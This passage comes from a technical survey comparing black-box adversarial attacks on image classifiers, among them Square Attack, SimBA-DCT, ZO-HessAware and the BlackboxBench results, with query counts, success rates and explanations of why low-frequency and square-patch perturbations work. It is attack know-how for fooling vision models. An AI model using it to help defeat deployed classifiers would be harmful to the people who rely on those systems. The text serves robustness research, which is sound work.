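Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the square shape with a property of convolutions. A filter's output can change the most when the whole filter lies inside the changed area. If the filter covers $s \times s$ pixels and the changed area is an $a \times b$ rectangle, the number of positions where it fits is

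$$(a - s + 1)(b - s + 1).$$

If 100 changed pixels form a 10 × 10 square, a 3 × 3 filter fits entirely inside it at 64 positions. The filter fits at 46 positions if the pixels form a 25 × 4 rectangle, and at none if they form a 50 × 2 rectangle.

This explains why compact patches beat scattered pixels, but not why every pixel in a patch should change by the same amount. A filter that detects edges may have weights that add up to zero, and then it gives no response inside a uniform patch. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose uniform colours because they worked well in tests. Their comparison on ResNet-50, with stripes as the starting pattern in every row, separates the two effects:

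| Pixels changed in each trial | Signs within a colour channel | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | All the same | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | All the same | 93 | 16 |
| Square | All the same | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square cut the mean query count by 62%, even when the signs inside the square were random. Making the signs equal then halved the remaining count.

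The last step makes the patches smooth, so Square Attack benefits from low frequencies without using a cosine transform. A uniform square 50 pixels wide has about 94% of its squared length in the lowest eighth of frequencies along each axis, compared with about 13% for a square 3 pixels wide. The attacker therefore starts with mostly low-frequency changes and moves on to finer ones, much as SimBA-DCT adds higher-frequency waves when its first list runs out. The median attack on ResNet-50 ends after 11 queries and uses almost only the largest squares.

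The stripes don't fit this explanation as well. They are constant from top to bottom but random from left to right, so a cut-off at $r = 1/8$ would keep only about an eighth of their squared length. Still, the median query count on VGG-16 was one, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images that the attack eventually fooled. A pattern with fine detail can therefore be an excellent starting point, even though low frequencies are a good place to search.

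### Square Attack against both ideas

Ye and colleagues tested ZO-HessAware on a ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the same limit that Andriushchenko and colleagues used in *Square Attack*. The table compares the best version of ZO-HessAware, which uses squared gradients and descent checking, with that paper's results. All attacks are untargeted.

| | Mean queries | Median queries | Failure rate |
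|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-HessAware, diagonal | 945 | 561 | Below 1% |
| Bandits | 727 | 136 | 1.4% |
| DFO-CMA | 270 | 143 | 0.0% |
| SignHunter | 129 | 39 | 0.1% |
| Square Attack | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |

ZO-HessAware needed about 13 times as many queries on average as Square Attack. The two papers used different images and perhaps different trained copies of the network, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. How the papers counted failures hardly matters, because both attacks almost always succeeded. DFO-CMA comes closest to the original aim of Hessian-aware search, since it uses CMA-ES to learn a covariance over a grid of tiles during the attack. It needed 3.7 times as many queries as Square Attack. SignHunter estimates the signs of the gradient by flipping groups of pixels together.

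These comparisons don't prove that curvature is useless, because the attacks also differ in how they search. ZO-HessAware uses a batch of queries for each gradient estimate, while Square Attack tests a full-sized change with every query. But under this limit, an attacker saves far more queries by changing the search rule than Ye and colleagues saved over NES.

Low-frequency search is more competitive with Square Attack under an L2 limit, where the attacker cannot change every pixel by the full amount. Square Attack then moves part of the allowed change from one patch to another to keep the total length at the limit. On ResNet-50, Square Attack averaged 616 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 582, but Square Attack failed on 0.7% of images, compared with 12.7% for SimBA-DCT. On the images where both attacks and Bandits succeeded, Square Attack took 287 queries and SimBA-DCT took 563. BABIES, which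 uses the same cosine waves as SimBA-DCT, roughly matched or beat Square Attack in Tran and colleagues' tests, so SimBA-DCT's deficit does not show that these waves are poor directions. SimBA-DCT's short, permanent steps are probably a large part of the reason for the deficit.

Andriushchenko and colleagues similarly criticize SimBA because it can't undo a bad step, since all later steps are perpendicular to it. The weakness is clearest on an adversarially trained MNIST network whose local gradients are misleading. With an L2 limit of 2.5, the network still classified 75.8% of images correctly after SimBA, 36.0% after a standard gradient attack with full access to the network and 100 restarts, and 2.4% after Square Attack. When local gradients are misleading, an attacker does better by testing large changes directly.

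### The BlackboxBench comparison

*BlackboxBench* compares many more attacks under one set of rules. Its 2025 version includes 29 query attacks, of which 16 use scores and 13 use only labels. The team attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, with an L-infinity limit of 0.03 or an L2 limit of 3. Results varied little across five random sets of images, so the choice of images is not a serious problem at this scale.

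None of the 29 attacks is Hessian-aware in Ye and colleagues' sense. ZO-HessAware is missing, and so are ZOO and ZO-AdaMM. Three of the included attacks use related ideas:

- The Evolutionary Attack is a label-only method that learns a covariance with CMA-ES.
- BABIES measures curvature along one wave at a time.
- GeoDA assumes that the decision boundary has little curvature.

The benchmark therefore cannot show whether estimating a Hessian saves queries. It includes many more low-frequency attacks than Hessian-aware ones, including SimBA, BABIES, QEBA, the label-only Triangle Attack, and PPBA, by Li, Ji and colleagues, which learns from past successes.

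Square Attack performed best among the score-based random searches, which also include SimBA, PPBA and BABIES. The paper plots most of these results and leaves the exact counts to an online leaderboard. It identifies PPBA as one of the attacks that still performed well under small perturbation limits. At a limit of 32/255, every attack in that test reached 100% success except NES, which reached 79%, so a large limit hides most of the differences between them.

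The shared rules suit some attacks better than others. The team ran most attacks under both kinds of limit, even those designed for only one. BABIES was designed for L2 limits, and Tran and colleagues warn that it may not beat the best attacks under L-infinity limits. The L2 limit of 3 is also strict for SimBA-DCT, whose changes to images averaged slightly more than that in its own paper. The benchmark averages query counts only over successful attacks, so the counts need to be read together with the success rates.

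### Smaller images are not smaller search spaces

*BlackboxBench* tested attacks on images resized to between 32 and 400 pixels per side and found that they succeeded less often on smaller images, which seems to contradict the case for low-frequency search. The paper explains that an attacker with fewer dimensions to search may have to move further to reach the decision boundary.

The explanation is geometrically sound and agrees with Guo, Frank and Weinberger's exact-gradient test, in which low-frequency changes needed a larger norm. But the experiment changes the network's input image, whereas a low-frequency attacker keeps the image at full size and restricts only the trial changes.

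Using smaller images also makes the perturbation limit stricter, regardless of the search method. With an L-infinity limit of 0.03, the largest possible change has an L2 length of 11.6 on a 224 × 224 colour image but only 1.7 on a 32 × 32 one. The attacker on the smaller image is therefore restricted to much shorter changes as well as fewer directions. A fairer test would keep the images at full size and vary only the frequency ratio.

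### Attackers with a surrogate model

The best attacks in *BlackboxBench* use a surrogate model as well as queries. MCG leads among score-based attacks, with PRGF close behind, and CISA leads among label-only ones:

| | Answers used | What the surrogate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| PRGF | Scores | Its gradient guides the choice of trial directions |
| MCG | Scores | It helps train a generator of misleading changes, which the attacker adapts to the target |
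| CISA | Labels | It supplies a misleading starting image and guides later moves |

Cheng and colleagues developed PRGF, and their covariance formula explains its advantage. Low-frequency attackers know only that the gradient is likely to be smooth. If the surrogate resembles the target, its gradient gives the attacker a specific direction for each image, and even a modest cosine similarity with the true gradient makes that direction as useful as thousands of random ones.

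The advantage did not extend to success rate at the smallest L-infinity limit, 1/255, where MCG and Square Attack tied for the highest rate at 31%. At that limit, the size of the allowed change may matter more than the search method.

The query count also leaves out the computation needed to train a surrogate. Andriushchenko and colleagues raise this issue, especially for ImageNet, and exclude surrogate-based attacks from their comparison. A surrogate's usefulness also depends on how closely it matches the target. *BlackboxBench* reports that misleading images rarely transfer between normally and adversarially trained networks, and suggests that the two kinds of network rely on different frequencies. An attacker without a suitable surrogate has more reason to use smooth directions, which need no training data or second model.

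### Low frequencies in label-only attacks

Label-only attacks still use low-frequency sampling, despite CISA's lead. In the benchmark, QEBA draws its directions from low DCT frequencies, while NonLinear-BA and PSBA draw theirs from a trained autoencoder with 9,408 dimensions. All three use the same basic loop as HopSkipJumpAttack, and they reduced the size of the perturbation at similar rates. This is further evidence that a learned space need not beat a simple low-frequency one on large images. Triangle Attack also searches low frequencies, but uses the geometry of triangles instead of estimating the boundary's normal. More recently, DPAttack's frequency-matched start has shown that frequency information can still help at very small query budgets.

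Under L-infinity limits, though, some attacks with no frequency restriction did better. RayS searches over patterns of plus and minus signs for the direction in which the boundary is closest, and the Sign Flip Attack randomly flips some of the signs in its current change to the image. In targeted attacks on defended classifiers, both succeeded on more than 70% of images, compared with around 40% for QEBA and its two relatives. The difference may be due as much to the limit as to frequency, because RayS and the Sign Flip Attack were built for L-infinity limits, while QEBA's search reduces the L2 distance.

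Defences can change the ranking in other ways. Adding random noise to each query mainly increased the number of queries attacks needed, whereas adversarial training left query counts roughly unchanged but sharply reduced success rates. A paper that reports only the average number of queries would therefore make adversarial training seem ineffective.

### ConvNeXt and vision transformers

Most of the query savings from curvature and low frequencies were measured on ResNet-50, Inception v3 and VGG networks. In *BlackboxBench*, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were the easiest to attack. The newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were usually harder. Inception v3 was about as resistant as these two to some attacks, including Bandits and Parsimonious.

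The team measured difficulty by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate, which can rank networks in the wrong order when many attacks fail. The conclusion seems safe here because attacks on the two newer networks generally needed more queries and succeeded less often.

Their explanation is less certain. They drew the decision boundaries on planes through randomly chosen images and found large, continuous regions for the newer networks but many small fragments for ResNet-50 and VGG-19. An attacker near many fragments has more chances to reach a wrong class. But each plane shows very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions, and the networks also differ in accuracy and training.

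Newer networks are more resistant, so an attacker should expect to need more queries against them than a count such as Square Attack's 73 on ResNet-50, which is an easy target. Their resistance does not by itself make low-frequency search less useful, and CGBA and DPAttack both worked well on vision transformers.
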